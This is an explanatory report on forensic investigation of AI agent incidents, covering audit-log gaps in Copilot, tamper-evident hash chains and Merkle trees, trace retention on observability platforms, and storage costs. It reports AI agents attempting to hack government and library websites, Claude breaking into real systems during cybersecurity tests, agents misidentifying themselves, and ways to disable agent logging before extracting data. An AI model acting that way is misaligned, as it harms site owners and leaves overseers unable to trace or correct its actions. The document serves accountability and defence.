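An audit log can record the right user but omit what the agent did. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using files that the signed-in user has permission to open. Its audit record should list every file it read for an answer. These reads are logged as Copilot interactions, so an investigator who searches only for ordinary file-access events would miss them even when logging works.

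On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman noticed that some of these reads were missing from the log. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* (Pistachio), his account of the problem, explains that a user could cause this by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, and that it could also happen by accident. Korman had been testing a product that relied on the log, not looking for a security flaw.

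Korman describes the log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains more precisely that the event was in the log but lacked the file's name. An investigator could therefore see that someone had used Copilot, but not that Copilot had read, say, a confidential contract. The flaw was at least a year old. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

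Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft and later published its replies. On 2 August, Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It refused to issue a CVE number, a public identifier for a security flaw, because it would install the fix itself and customers wouldn't have to do anything. When Korman objected that this contradicted Microsoft's policy, it answered that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". On 14 August, it told him it had no plans to notify customers.

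After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it or citing it as a reference. The audit record now listed the files that Copilot had read. In records from before the fix, a missing file name is not evidence that Copilot did not read the file. If the company saved Copilot's responses, they may show which file a summary came from.

A later gap affected changes to agents themselves. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of administrative action produced no audit events in tests from late August 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation logging, published the result and then extracted data anonymously. Copilot's audit events require a signed-in user, so the conversation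 would not have produced one either.

Microsoft fixed the logging by early October 2025, but logging for two of the four events later became unreliable again. In March 2026, Datadog was still seeing the problem, and Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce it. Operators can run the same kind of test by performing each action they rely on the log to record, waiting a day and checking for the entry.

### Attribution from outside

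The owner of a public website has none of the agent operator's records and may see only requests from an unknown visitor. In 2026 the nonprofit research organisation Transluce investigated several cases of this kind using public data. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines records from a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had used the service to reach sites they could not access directly.

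The researchers found attempts to hack three public data providers. They used shared targets, tactics and timing to link two of the attempts, against Data USA and an Australian government health institute, to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. They did not directly link the third attempt, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, to that group. Simpler data requests from November 2025 targeted some of the same sources, but the researchers were less sure that the same agents had made them.

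None of the hacking attempts appeared to succeed, but the public records were incomplete, and the agents could have used private scans or other services. On the day of publication, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had infiltrated Australian government websites. This was probably the same activity.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described more specific clues. On 17 June, agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site. More than 10,000 contained a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those asked for a combination of year, measure and states that matched one question in a public test of web research. The agents were probably trying to answer that question, but anyone can use a public test, so the match doesn't show who ran them. The tag points towards OpenAI, but any sender could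 have added it, so it is weaker evidence than a credential that the operator issued.

Similar behaviour isn't enough to identify an operator. Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests through a Portuguese web archive, 13 of them with attack code. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI, although the tactics and dates resembled those of activity they had attributed to the company. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists three further cases from October 2026. Two are marked "Model and operator unknown", and the entry for the third lists MiniMax, GLM and Grok models.

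Agents' statements about themselves are also unreliable. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were searching a Chinese map service. Some called themselves Claude, but the researchers thought these agents were probably mistaken. The agents' code ran on Tencent's cloud platform, in a setup consistent with that of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model family. Other companies can rent machines from Tencent, so the location alone did not identify the operator. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that Tencent later admitted it had been testing the agents.

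## Tamper evidence and commercial observability platforms

Transluce had to identify agents from the traces they left on other people's websites. An operator investigating its own agent has far more evidence. But outsiders may not trust records the operator could have edited, and the platform that stored the records may already have deleted them.

### What makes a record good evidence

A record needs five properties to be good evidence. It should be complete, so that if an event has no entry, it didn't happen. Its timestamps should be accurate enough to put events in order. A reader should be able to tell which program or person wrote each entry. Any change to an entry should be detectable. The record must still exist when the investigation begins.

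A record can have some of these properties and lack the others. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that auditors already distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record). For example, a log can accurately record three refunds and omit a fourth.

### Hash chains

An append-only log lets programs add entries but not change or delete old ones. A hash chain can't prevent such changes, but it can make them visible. For each entry e(i), the recorder uses a hash function H to compute

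h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

and stores the result with the entry. The starting value h(0) is fixed, so each hash depends on its own entry and on every entry before it.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, but a toy function is enough to show the principle. Let H(p, e) be the remainder when 31p + e is divided by 997, and let h(0) be 0. The shop's log contains the account numbers of three refunds. An employee tries to hide the refund agent's mistake by changing 2087 in the log to 5310, the account of the Ana Silva who was owed the money.

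| Entry | Account | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1144 | 147 | 147 |
| 2 | 2087, changed to 5310 | 662 | 894 |
| 3 | 3902 | 496 | 709 |

The original second hash is 662, the remainder of 31 × 147 + 2087 = 6644. An auditor who recomputes it from the edited entry gets 894 and knows that something changed. The employee could replace the stored 662 with 894, but the third hash would no longer match. If the employee replaces that too, the log is consistent again, and only someone who had kept the number 496 elsewhere could detect the edit.

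*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that includes a sequence number in each hash. Its checking function reports the first break in the chain and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link or an altered row. The recorder has to write the same data in the same form every time, or harmless formatting differences would look like tampering.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a similar chain on a log of 10,000 artificial events. They edited or deleted an entry at each of ten positions, and the chain exposed every change except the one to the last entry. In their design, each entry stores only the hash of the one before it, so the log contains no hash of the last entry. The full system added a median of about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a tool call takes.

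### Merkle trees and outside anchors

Checking one entry in a chain can mean recomputing thousands of hashes. A Merkle tree makes this faster. The recorder hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. For eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                root
           /            \
       h1234            h5678
       /   \            /   \
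     h12   h34        h56   h78
     / \   / \        / \   / \
    h1 h2 h3 h4      h5 h6 h7 h8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor computes h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, uses h12 and h5678 to compute the root, and compares the result with a root received earlier. The other seven entries can stay private. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 KB. A related proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one.

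The employee who recomputed every later hash would defeat a Merkle tree too, unless someone else already had the root. Operators can therefore anchor the log by regularly sending the latest hash or root to a place they can't alter. Anchors also expose an operator that shows two parties different versions of a log, each of which would pass a check on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected none of ten such forks without anchors and all ten with them.

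The right place for an anchor depends on who might dispute the record. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient. Companies that already trust the same third party can use a public append-only log or a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time. The signature proves that the record existed by then, but not when the event took place. A public blockchain makes sense if the parties have not agreed on a third party to trust. The researchers' own system uses one, at an estimated $2.30 in fees for 100,000 events, but they did not compare it with the simpler options in practice.

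Anchoring does not protect events recorded since the last anchor. At one event per second and one anchor per 100 events, someone who takes over the machine could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history unnoticed. They could also write false entries from then on, which anchoring would not detect.

The agent should have no way to change the log. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends giving the agent's runtime a credential that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. The agent's tools should have no access to the log either. An agent whose tools can edit rows in the shop's database can also edit a log stored there. These restrictions protect the log from the agent but not from the operator's administrators. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust an operator that controls an append-only log.

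A hash chain can stay intact when the operator has to delete personal data. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover a digest of the content instead of the encrypted content. The operator can therefore erase a customer's text, keep the row and add an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes verification afterward.

### Accurate copies of false entries

A valid chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the anchor, but not that the entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a bug in the harness logged account C-5310 when the payment went to C-2087, the chain would preserve the wrong account number. Entries can also be falsified, as investigators found in transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026.

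Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a 2026 test in which Dai and colleagues put 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. In an example Zhao invented, a firm's agent has a signed, hash-chained log of three emails that passes every check, but the mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, recorded four. The second record reveals the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

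A receiving service can provide this second record by signing a receipt for each request. If the payments service signed "€84 to C-2087", neither the agent nor the shop could later alter the receipt without invalidating the signature. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes issuing such receipts and storing them in a log that the agent's owner can search. The log's operator could leave receipts out of the search results, so the paper suggests downloading the full log or sending each receipt to several independent logs.

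### Detecting missing records

Records often disappear without any tampering. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a system in which every service stays available and error rates stay low while one data transfer silently drops events. According to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, the OpenTelemetry Collector can hold outgoing data in a memory queue, which a crash can destroy. Elastic, which sells monitoring software built on the Collector, warns that the Collector can reject new data when this queue is full. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that the permission checker OPA instead drops its oldest decisions when its buffer is full. An agent that made thousands of harmless calls could therefore push an early, important decision out of the log.

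Sequence numbers make many of these losses visible. If the harness numbers each record and the platform receives 41, 42 and 44, record 43 is missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed recording system for groups of agents, has separately numbered channels for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. An action that bypasses these channels gets no number and leaves no gap. If a tool call starts a script that deletes files, the call gets a number but the deletions don't. The harness should assign numbers before any sampling and note which ones the sampler dropped, so that an investigator can tell a discarded record from a lost one.

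Record numbers alone don't reveal a loss at the end of a run. If the last record received is number 44, the agent may have stopped or the connection may have failed. A heartbeat, a message that a program sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report, helps if it includes the latest record number. A heartbeat with the number 47 would mean that three records had not arrived. If the heartbeats stop as well, the investigator knows only that reporting stopped. For example, one of Honeycomb's own services sent no telemetry for about 15 minutes and set off an alert, although it was working normally.

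When several programs don't number their actions in one shared sequence, investigators may still be able to estimate how many actions are missing from the logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one log contains 90 actions, another contains 80, and 72 appear in both. The second log contains 72 of the first log's 90 actions, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all actions, there were 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 in total. The two logs together contain 98, so about two actions appear in neither.

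This assumes that the logs lose records independently. If the same network failure affects both, they tend to miss the same actions and the estimate is too low. In the paper's main experiment, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs when the method also used a record of the affected system's final state, but in only 10 of 277 with the two telemetry logs alone. The researchers excluded another 23 planned runs because of integrity problems. If those count as failures, the first result no longer meets the paper's own standard. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing actions and does not identify them.

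### Six current products

Many operators store agent traces on a commercial platform. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that products such as LangSmith and Langfuse assume the logs can change and that one party both produces and reads them. This suits a team fixing its own software. LangChain's *Usage and billing*, Langfuse's *Data Retention*, Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* and the other makers' documentation describe these defaults:

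| Product | What it stores | Default retention | Deletion, export and audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | At most 25,000 spans per trace, within hourly limits | 14 days; up to 180 days for extended traces | Nobody can restore a deleted trace |
| Langfuse | All traces sent to it | No automatic deletion; cloud customers can view 30 days, 90 days or 3 years, depending on the plan | Customers can delete single traces; scheduled export on request; audit logs outlast the traces |
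| Braintrust | Logs, experiments and datasets | 14 or 30 days, depending on the plan; longer for a fee | Manual deletion on any plan; a log of deletions; export to cloud storage |
| Datadog's general tracing | Spans that it indexes | 15 or 30 days, depending on the plan | Audit logs for 90 days, or 7 if Audit Trail is off |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Traces, logs and metrics, once Transaction Search is on | Depends on the customer's CloudWatch settings | Export to Datadog, Grafana Cloud or Elastic |
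| Azure SRE Agent | Nine types of event, including tool inputs, outputs and approvals | Depends on the customer's Application Insights settings | A separate log of changes to the agent and its log store |

The shorter retention periods could easily expire before a complaint arrives. Ana Silva complained on 2 April about the refund of 24 March. Splunk, another monitoring service, keeps raw traces for 8 days, so it would have deleted the refund's trace on 1 April. LangSmith's 14-day period would have left the shop five days to find and copy the trace. After that, even LangChain's support staff can't restore a trace, according to the company's article *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?*

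Some platforms keep a trace longer if someone views it before it expires. Datadog keeps viewed traces for as long as the customer has an account, and Splunk keeps them for up to 13 months. In LangSmith, a note that an employee adds in the interface does not extend a trace's retention, but an automation rule can. If the rule matches one span, LangSmith extends retention for the whole trace. The shop could write such a rule for `issue_refund`, but LangSmith blocks these rules once the customer reaches the customer's own monthly limit for extended traces.

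Langfuse customers can copy part of a trace into a dataset, which doesn't expire. But if the operator has set a retention period, Langfuse deletes the original trace, including its timings and any steps that weren't copied. Scheduled export to the operator's own storage preserves more. An operator that hosts Langfuse itself may also still have deleted data if it had turned on versioning in its storage, because Langfuse doesn't remove older versions.

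Retention also matters because the AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Zhao reports that the underlying requirement for such systems to record events starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Since 14 September 2026, LangSmith's cloud service has kept new traces for at most 180 days, and six months is at least 181. An operator that relied on these traces as its legally required logs would therefore have to export them. According to LangChain's instructions for administrators, the extended retention period was 400 days by default before this change. Older traces keep the period they had.

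Size and usage limits can remove the part of a run that matters most. LangSmith, which calls each span a "run", rejects everything after the 25,000th span in a trace. In a very long agent run, these would be the last spans, closest to the harm. LangSmith also rejects data when a customer exceeds its hourly allowance or a monthly limit the customer has set. An agent stuck in a loop could use up the hourly allowance and leave later failures unrecorded. Software from LangChain, LangSmith's developer, retries rejected requests, but the company warns that this may not help if the overload lasts.

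Someone with enough access can also delete a trace on purpose. Langfuse's *Privacy FAQ* says customers can delete individual traces through the interface or programmatically. Braintrust records every deletion and offers to check whether its retention rules caused a loss. According to its retention guide, those rules don't apply to its audit logs. A Datadog customer that had left Audit Trail off would have lost the audit entries for 24 March by the end of that month.

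AgentCore and Azure SRE Agent send their records to log services in the customer's own cloud account. The customer can choose how long to keep them, but the people who run the agent may also be able to change or delete its logs. AWS's *Debugging production agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability* warns that turning off Transaction Search stops all further trace collection, so an investigator who finds no traces should check when Transaction Search was on. According to Microsoft, a separate Activity Log on Azure records operations on the agent and its Application Insights store, so it should include a record if either was deleted.

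### How long model providers keep data

The model provider may also have a copy of the inputs and outputs. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default retention period for API data is 30 days, which Ezell and colleagues also reported for Anthropic in 2025. A 30-day copy from the 24 March refund would have expired on 23 April.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps no copy. Customers often have good privacy reasons for this, but an operator that also leaves prompts out of its traces may have no copy of what the model read. Even if the operator has saved everything, an investigator can't check its records against a provider's copy that the operator couldn't edit.

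If an operator lacks the space to save every input in full, Darinor suggests hashing each one and saving at least the retrieved documents and memory entries, since those differ between runs and are hard to recover later.

### When a platform's record is enough

A platform's record is usually enough when a team is investigating its own agent, nobody disputes the data, and the trace is recent and contains the full text. In an AWS example, an agent called a percentage calculator 86 times because its prompt told it to continue until the answer was exact. The dashboard showed no errors, but the trace contained the repeated calls and the prompt. The team could fix the prompt without proving that the trace was genuine. A LangSmith trace with full content would probably have led the shop to the outdated staff note if someone had opened it by 7 April.

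A claim that something never happened needs stronger evidence. Suppose the shop says its agent sent no refunds to the wrong customer in March. The entry for C-2087 is enough to refute this. To support the claim, the shop would need evidence that rules out an unrecorded refund to the wrong customer. Zhao proves that no sound method can confirm such a claim from records written only by the party under investigation, even if that party signs and anchors them, because the records would be the same whether or not an unrecorded payment had occurred. The shop would have to compare its traces with the payments service's own ledger, and that ledger would have to cover every way the agent could pay.

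An operator therefore needs a separate evidence store if customers, courts or other companies may challenge its records, if the agent or an employee could have altered them, or if complaints may arrive after the platform deletes its traces. The refund shop could leave timings and routine debugging to the platform. It would keep the full model inputs, every refund call and every approval in the separate store, give the harness a write-only credential, and send a daily hash to someone outside the company. The harness should also fail closed for refunds, meaning it pays only after saving a record of the request. A logging failure would then delay refunds, but searches and other harmless calls could continue.

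## The cost of storing full records, and what to leave out

Saving the full model input at every step is expensive because each input repeats nearly everything in the one before. An operator can avoid most of this cost by storing repeated text only once. After that, the price depends more on how the platform charges for recording and searching data than on the number of bytes.

### Why full inputs grow with the square of run length

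Suppose the first input has c tokens and every step adds d more, counting both the model's output and the tool's result. The input at step k then has c + d(k − 1) tokens. Over n steps, the full inputs add up to

nc + dn(n − 1)/2.

An operator that saves the starting context once, and after that only what each step adds, stores c + nd tokens. With c = 10,000, d = 2,000 and about four bytes per token, the totals are:

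| Steps | Every full input | Additions only |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41.8 million tokens, 167 MB | 410,000 tokens, 1.6 MB |
| 400 | 163.6 million tokens, 654 MB | 810,000 tokens, 3.2 MB |

Doubling a run's length nearly quadruples the total size of the full inputs but only doubles that of the additions. The provider's bill grows like the full inputs, as *Agentic Context Management* (2026) shows with the same calculation. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached, but they charge for it on every call. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), the share of the model bill for rereading cached text rose with context length, from 13% to 53% in one set of runs and from 30% to 73% in another.

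*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk. In one test, an agent repeatedly read a 2 KB status file. LlamaIndex, which saved the whole history after every round, left 3.7 MB after 50 rounds, 14.7 MB after 100 and 56.3 MB after 200. LangGraph left 323 MB after 200. Keeping only LlamaIndex's newest snapshot reduced its 56.3 MB to 645 KB. Discarding the older snapshots is safe only while the history keeps growing, because after compaction the newest one may contain a summary in place of the original text.

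A storage estimate has to count steps from the start of the conversation, not from the latest request. Ten identical tasks took up 95.2 MB of storage when run in one continuing LangGraph conversation, compared with 5.8 MB when each had its own conversation.

### Storing each block once

To store repeated text once, the harness splits every input into blocks, such as the system prompt, a message or a tool result. It computes a hash of each block and uses the hash as the block's name. If the store already has a block with that name, the harness doesn't write it again. The record of a step is then just an ordered list of names. With shortened hashes, two steps of the refund run might look like this:

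```
step 11:  7c1e  a09b  ...  52d8
step 12:  7c1e  a09b  ...  52d8  e4f3
```

Here `7c1e` is the system prompt with the tool definitions, `a09b` is Ana Silva's complaint and `e4f3` is what step 11 added. An investigator can rebuild the input at step 12 by fetching the blocks in order.

The total size of the lists still grows with the square of run length. In the 200-step example, they contain 20,100 names, which take 0.64 MB at 32 bytes each. In a 2,000-step run, they would take 64 MB, four times as much as the text. The harness can avoid this by recording each list as a reference to the previous list plus the new names.

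Yu and colleagues applied hash-named storage to the files of the seven frameworks that save anything. This shrank the files by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and all 310 passed the restoration checks. The method works poorly on nearly identical text. LangGraph's saved states change slightly at every turn, so they still took up 0.50 MB per task. Compressing everything into a single archive would have left about 0.04 MB, but reading one step would then require unpacking the whole archive.

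File formats can also hide repetition. LangGraph's database contained the same content about twelve times, but a search for repeated pieces in the raw file found almost none because the database splits long values across pages. Storage that removes duplicates from raw files may therefore save little space, so the harness should hash the blocks before writing them to a database.

Compaction reduces the saving because it limits the size of each input. If the inputs average 100,000 tokens, 200 full copies take 80 MB instead of 167 MB. The hash-named store still holds all the original text, plus the summaries. With four summaries of 5,000 tokens each, it would be about 47 times smaller than the full copies, compared with 102 times without compaction. Both ratios exclude the lists of names.

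How the store detects repetition also affects its size. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that providers charge the cached price only for input before the first change. If the harness shortens the second turn, the provider bills that turn and every later one as new. A log that saves everything after the first change would likewise store all the later turns again, but a store that names each turn by a hash of its content would add only the shortened turn.

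Images can take far more space than text. If an agent takes a 1 MB screenshot at each of 200 steps and keeps them all in its context, the full inputs for the run contain about 20 GB of images. Storing each screenshot once reduces this to 200 MB, which is still over a hundred times the size of the text. Two screenshots that differ only in the clock have different hashes, so the store keeps both.

Large tool outputs can also make a full record large, even when the model's inputs are small. If a tool returns a 50 MB file and the harness passes on only 20,000 characters, a full record still needs all 50 MB, and hashing saves no space the first time a file appears.

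### The bill for 100,000 runs a day

Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 runs a day, each like the 200-step example. Over 30 days, storing the full inputs takes 502 TB, and storing only the additions takes 4.9 TB. Those runs also produce about 1.2 billion events, counting each model call and each tool call as one.

Object storage, which holds files without indexing their contents, is the cheapest place to keep the data. Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026* gives $0.023 per GB per month for the first 50 TB of AWS's standard class, and flagbase.dev's *Amazon S3 Pricing* lists $0.022 and then $0.021 for larger amounts. Datadog's *Pricing* lists $0.10 per GB to take in logs and $1.70 per million events to make them searchable for 15 days. Langfuse's *Pricing* lists $8 per 100,000 traces, steps and evaluation scores combined, falling to $6 at high volumes.

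LangSmith charges per trace. *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)* lists a rate of $2.50 per 1,000 traces, while a comparison by Langfuse, a competitor, lists $5. The price may have changed between the two publications.

| Monthly charge | Full inputs | Additions only |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage for 30 days of data | $11,100 | $113 |
| Datadog, taking in logs | $50,200 | $490 |
| Datadog, indexing for 15 days | $2,040 | $2,040 |
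| Langfuse, 1.2 billion units | $72,500 | $72,500 |
| LangSmith, 3 million traces | $7,500 to $15,000 | $7,500 to $15,000 |

Once the operator has removed the repetition, storing the bytes costs $113. Indexing costs 18 times as much, and Langfuse's list price is about 640 times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair to the platforms, which also provide search, dashboards and evaluation, and large customers can negotiate. But an operator who looked only at the platform's bill could easily conclude, wrongly, that full records are unaffordable.

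What a vendor charges for also affects what operators are tempted to leave out. Langfuse advises customers who want a lower bill to send fewer units. Shortening the text doesn't reduce the number of units, but omitting tool calls does, and investigators need them. LangSmith charges the same for a trace with 200 steps as for one with three, but full inputs could quickly exhaust its hourly data allowance. According to LangChain, a span that starts at 2 MB and grows to 3 MB in an update uses 5 MB of that allowance. Datadog charges for its agent product by the number of model calls.

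Cloud providers' own logging services can also cost more than storage. AWS (2025) charges $0.50 per GB to take in logs from programs on Lambda, its service for running code without managing servers, and the rate falls to $0.05 at high volumes. The additions would cost about $2,460 a month at the starting rate. AWS calculates that taking in 60 TB of logs a month now costs $12,500, down from $30,000 under the old prices.

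Even plain object storage becomes expensive if the harness writes many small files. At flagbase.dev's rate of $0.005 per 1,000 writes, saving every step as its own file would cost $3,000 a month, while one file per run would cost $15. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, some cheaper storage classes also bill every file as at least 128 KB, so an 8 KB block would count as 16 times its size. The harness should therefore pack a run's new blocks into one file. These cheaper classes and the archive classes also have minimum storage periods of 30 to 180 days, and customers who delete a file earlier still pay for the rest of the period.

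Operators can also postpone indexing. Datadog's $0.10 charge includes copying logs to the customer's own object storage. If a complaint arrives later, the operator can scan the archive for $0.10 per compressed GB, plus the usual indexing price for the events that match. Scanning all 164 GB of additions from 24 March, the day of the refund, would cost at most about $16. The shop would need a permanent index of only run identifiers, times and account numbers, which would be small.

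### Measured sizes and overheads

The example describes a fleet of long runs. Measured runs vary enormously:

| Study | What it measured | Size |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) | Trace of one request to an agent | 4.6 MB on average, 27.46 MB at most |
| Yu and colleagues | Files left after questions about 600 KB of documents | 0 to 5.10 MB, depending on the framework |
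| Yu and colleagues | Published runs of 108 coding systems | 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB per task, averaged for each system |
| Yu and colleagues | Eight tasks in a company's system for preparing price quotes | Median 715 KB, 90th percentile 81 MB |

At 4.6 MB per run, a month of traces from 100,000 runs a day would cost about $317 to store. Budgeting from a typical run can underestimate the cost, because some tasks produce far more data. One task in the price-quote system left 131 MB, of which 79 MB was the framework's own traces and logs and 2.6 MB was finished work.

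The number of steps varies too. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports tens to a few hundred spans per run, with 64 in one example. At 64 spans, the Langfuse bill would fall to about $12,000.

Recording barely slows an agent down. In the XPerf tests, tracing added 0.1% to the time a request took, and the program that collected the traces used less than 5% of one processor core.

A larger record isn't necessarily better evidence. In the document test, CrewAI saved 0.32 MB per task and OpenAI's Agents SDK saved 0.33 MB. Yu and colleagues could rebuild the conversation before each model call from OpenAI's files, but not from CrewAI's, which didn't separate the calls. They could do this for six frameworks, with files of up to 5.10 MB, but only two of the six had saved the system prompt.

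### Choosing what to delete

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Search tools can help investigators with this, but it is a weak reason to delete text, because nobody knows in advance which part will be relevant. In the refund run, the relevant part was a single staff note.

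Operators who can't keep everything can choose among several policies. Each would lose a different kind of failure:

| Policy | Effect on the refund case | Failures it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 7 days | The record is gone by 31 March, two days before the complaint | Harm that someone notices late |
| Keep runs with side effects for longer | The refund run survives | Leaks through reading, actions the agent should have taken but didn't, and causes in earlier runs |
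| Delete the content but keep hashes | The shop can check a surviving copy of the note but can't recover lost wording | Failures caused by text that has since changed |
| Keep a run longer if an alert fires | Every call returned "ok", so an alert for errors never fires | Silent failures, and failures that trigger an alert after the deletion date |

Keeping runs with side effects for longer is the best of these options for a refund agent, but the operator has to define side effects broadly. If the agent had acted on memory entry M-41, the cause would lie in a session on 2 March in which it saved a note but paid no refund. A rule that kept only runs with payments would delete that session. The rule should also cover writes to memory and shared files, and all shell commands, since a script with a harmless name can still have side effects.

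*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes traces that can store a short preview of the model's input next to its hash. A preview taken from the start of the input would usually show the system prompt, which is nearly the same in every call. Hashing doesn't reliably protect privacy. If account numbers run from C-0000 to C-9999, anyone could hash all of them and see which result matches a stored hash. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents this.

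Extending retention after an alert helps only if the alert catches the runs that need investigating. An alert for refunds to an account other than the customer's own would have preserved the record of the refund run. In LangSmith, a rule can extend retention for every trace in a conversation, which may preserve evidence of a cause in an earlier request. But LangChain also turns extension on by default for new online evaluators, which score traces automatically. An evaluator that scored all 3 million traces would add about $7,500 a month, at $2.50 per 1,000 extensions. Routine runs could also use up the operator's monthly limit on extended traces before a serious failure occurred.

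Hash-named storage makes deletion harder. The staff note might appear in thousands of runs, so deleting one run must not remove the note from the others. But a customer's address must be deleted from the store once the last run that refers to it is deleted. Yu and colleagues recommend counting the references to each block and keeping a separate store for each of a platform's customers, because a shared store could reveal that two of them hold the same text.

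At these prices, storage cost is rarely a good reason to delete evidence. Keeping the additions from all 100,000 daily runs for six months would cost about $700 a month in object storage. Personal data is a much better reason, and operators should delete the blocks that contain it on a schedule instead of discarding whole runs. An operator who needs to save money should first remove repeated copies, then stop indexing text that nobody searches, and only then shorten the retention of runs that changed nothing.

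## Joining the records, finding the cause and replaying the run

A transcript, host records and audit logs each cover part of what happened in a run. Joining them into one timeline shows the order of events and often suggests a cause of the failure. An investigator can then test that suspected cause by replaying part of the run without it.

### Building one timeline

Investigators can more easily notice that a whole set of records is missing if they list the records that should exist before reading any of them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while assembling files for METR, and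 it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The next step is to join entries that share an identifier, such as a request number, and then match the rest by content and time. Each link needs to be graded "recorded" if both entries contain the same identifier, or "inferred" if the investigator matched them another way. The same method works when two organisations each hold part of the evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in 2026.

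Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can have different meanings. For example, the field `time` might contain the start of a call in one log and the end in another, which could make two events appear in the wrong order.

Clocks can differ too, but an investigator can often work out by how much. Suppose the ledger dates a refund to 14:01:55.0, while the harness sent the request at 14:02:10.0 and got the reply at 14:02:12.0. The ledger's clock must be 15 to 17 seconds behind the harness's. Another refund can narrow the range. If the harness sent that request at 14:05:30.0 and got the reply at 14:05:30.6, and the ledger dates the refund to 14:05:14.2, the difference is 15.8 to 16.4 seconds. If the difference stayed constant for those few minutes, the first refund happened between 14:02:10.8 and 14:02:11.4 on the harness's clock. The same correction applies to ledger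 entries with no matching tool call, such as payments made by a nightly script.

Part of the refund timeline might look like this:

| Time on the harness's clock | Event | Source | Link to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March, 14:01:20 | `search_notes` returns the staff note | Transcript, step 3 | Recorded: run `7f3a` |
| 14:01:50 to 14:01:58 | Records 31 and 32 are missing | Harness log | Gap |
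| 14:02:10 | The harness sends `issue_refund` for C-2087 | Transcript, step 12 | Recorded: run `7f3a` |
| 14:02:10.8 to 14:02:11.4 | €84 goes to C-2087 | Ledger, original time 14:01:55.0 | Recorded: request `rq-58` |
| 27 March, 09:12 | A colleague corrects the note | Edit history | Inferred: the old wording matches the text from step 3 |

The gap needs its own row because the missing records could be of a harmless search or another refund. If the ledger has no other refund from those seconds, the investigator can rule out a second payment through that service.

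### A worked example: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and message through services such as Telegram. It can run commands, send emails and manage calendars. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out what evidence OpenClaw leaves on disk. They read its source code, then performed actions one at a time in a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies.

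Nearly everything is in a hidden folder named `.openclaw`, except for the runtime logs:

| File or folder | Evidence |
|---|---|
| `agents/<id>/sessions/<sessionId>.jsonl` | The transcript, with messages, available reasoning text, tool calls and results |
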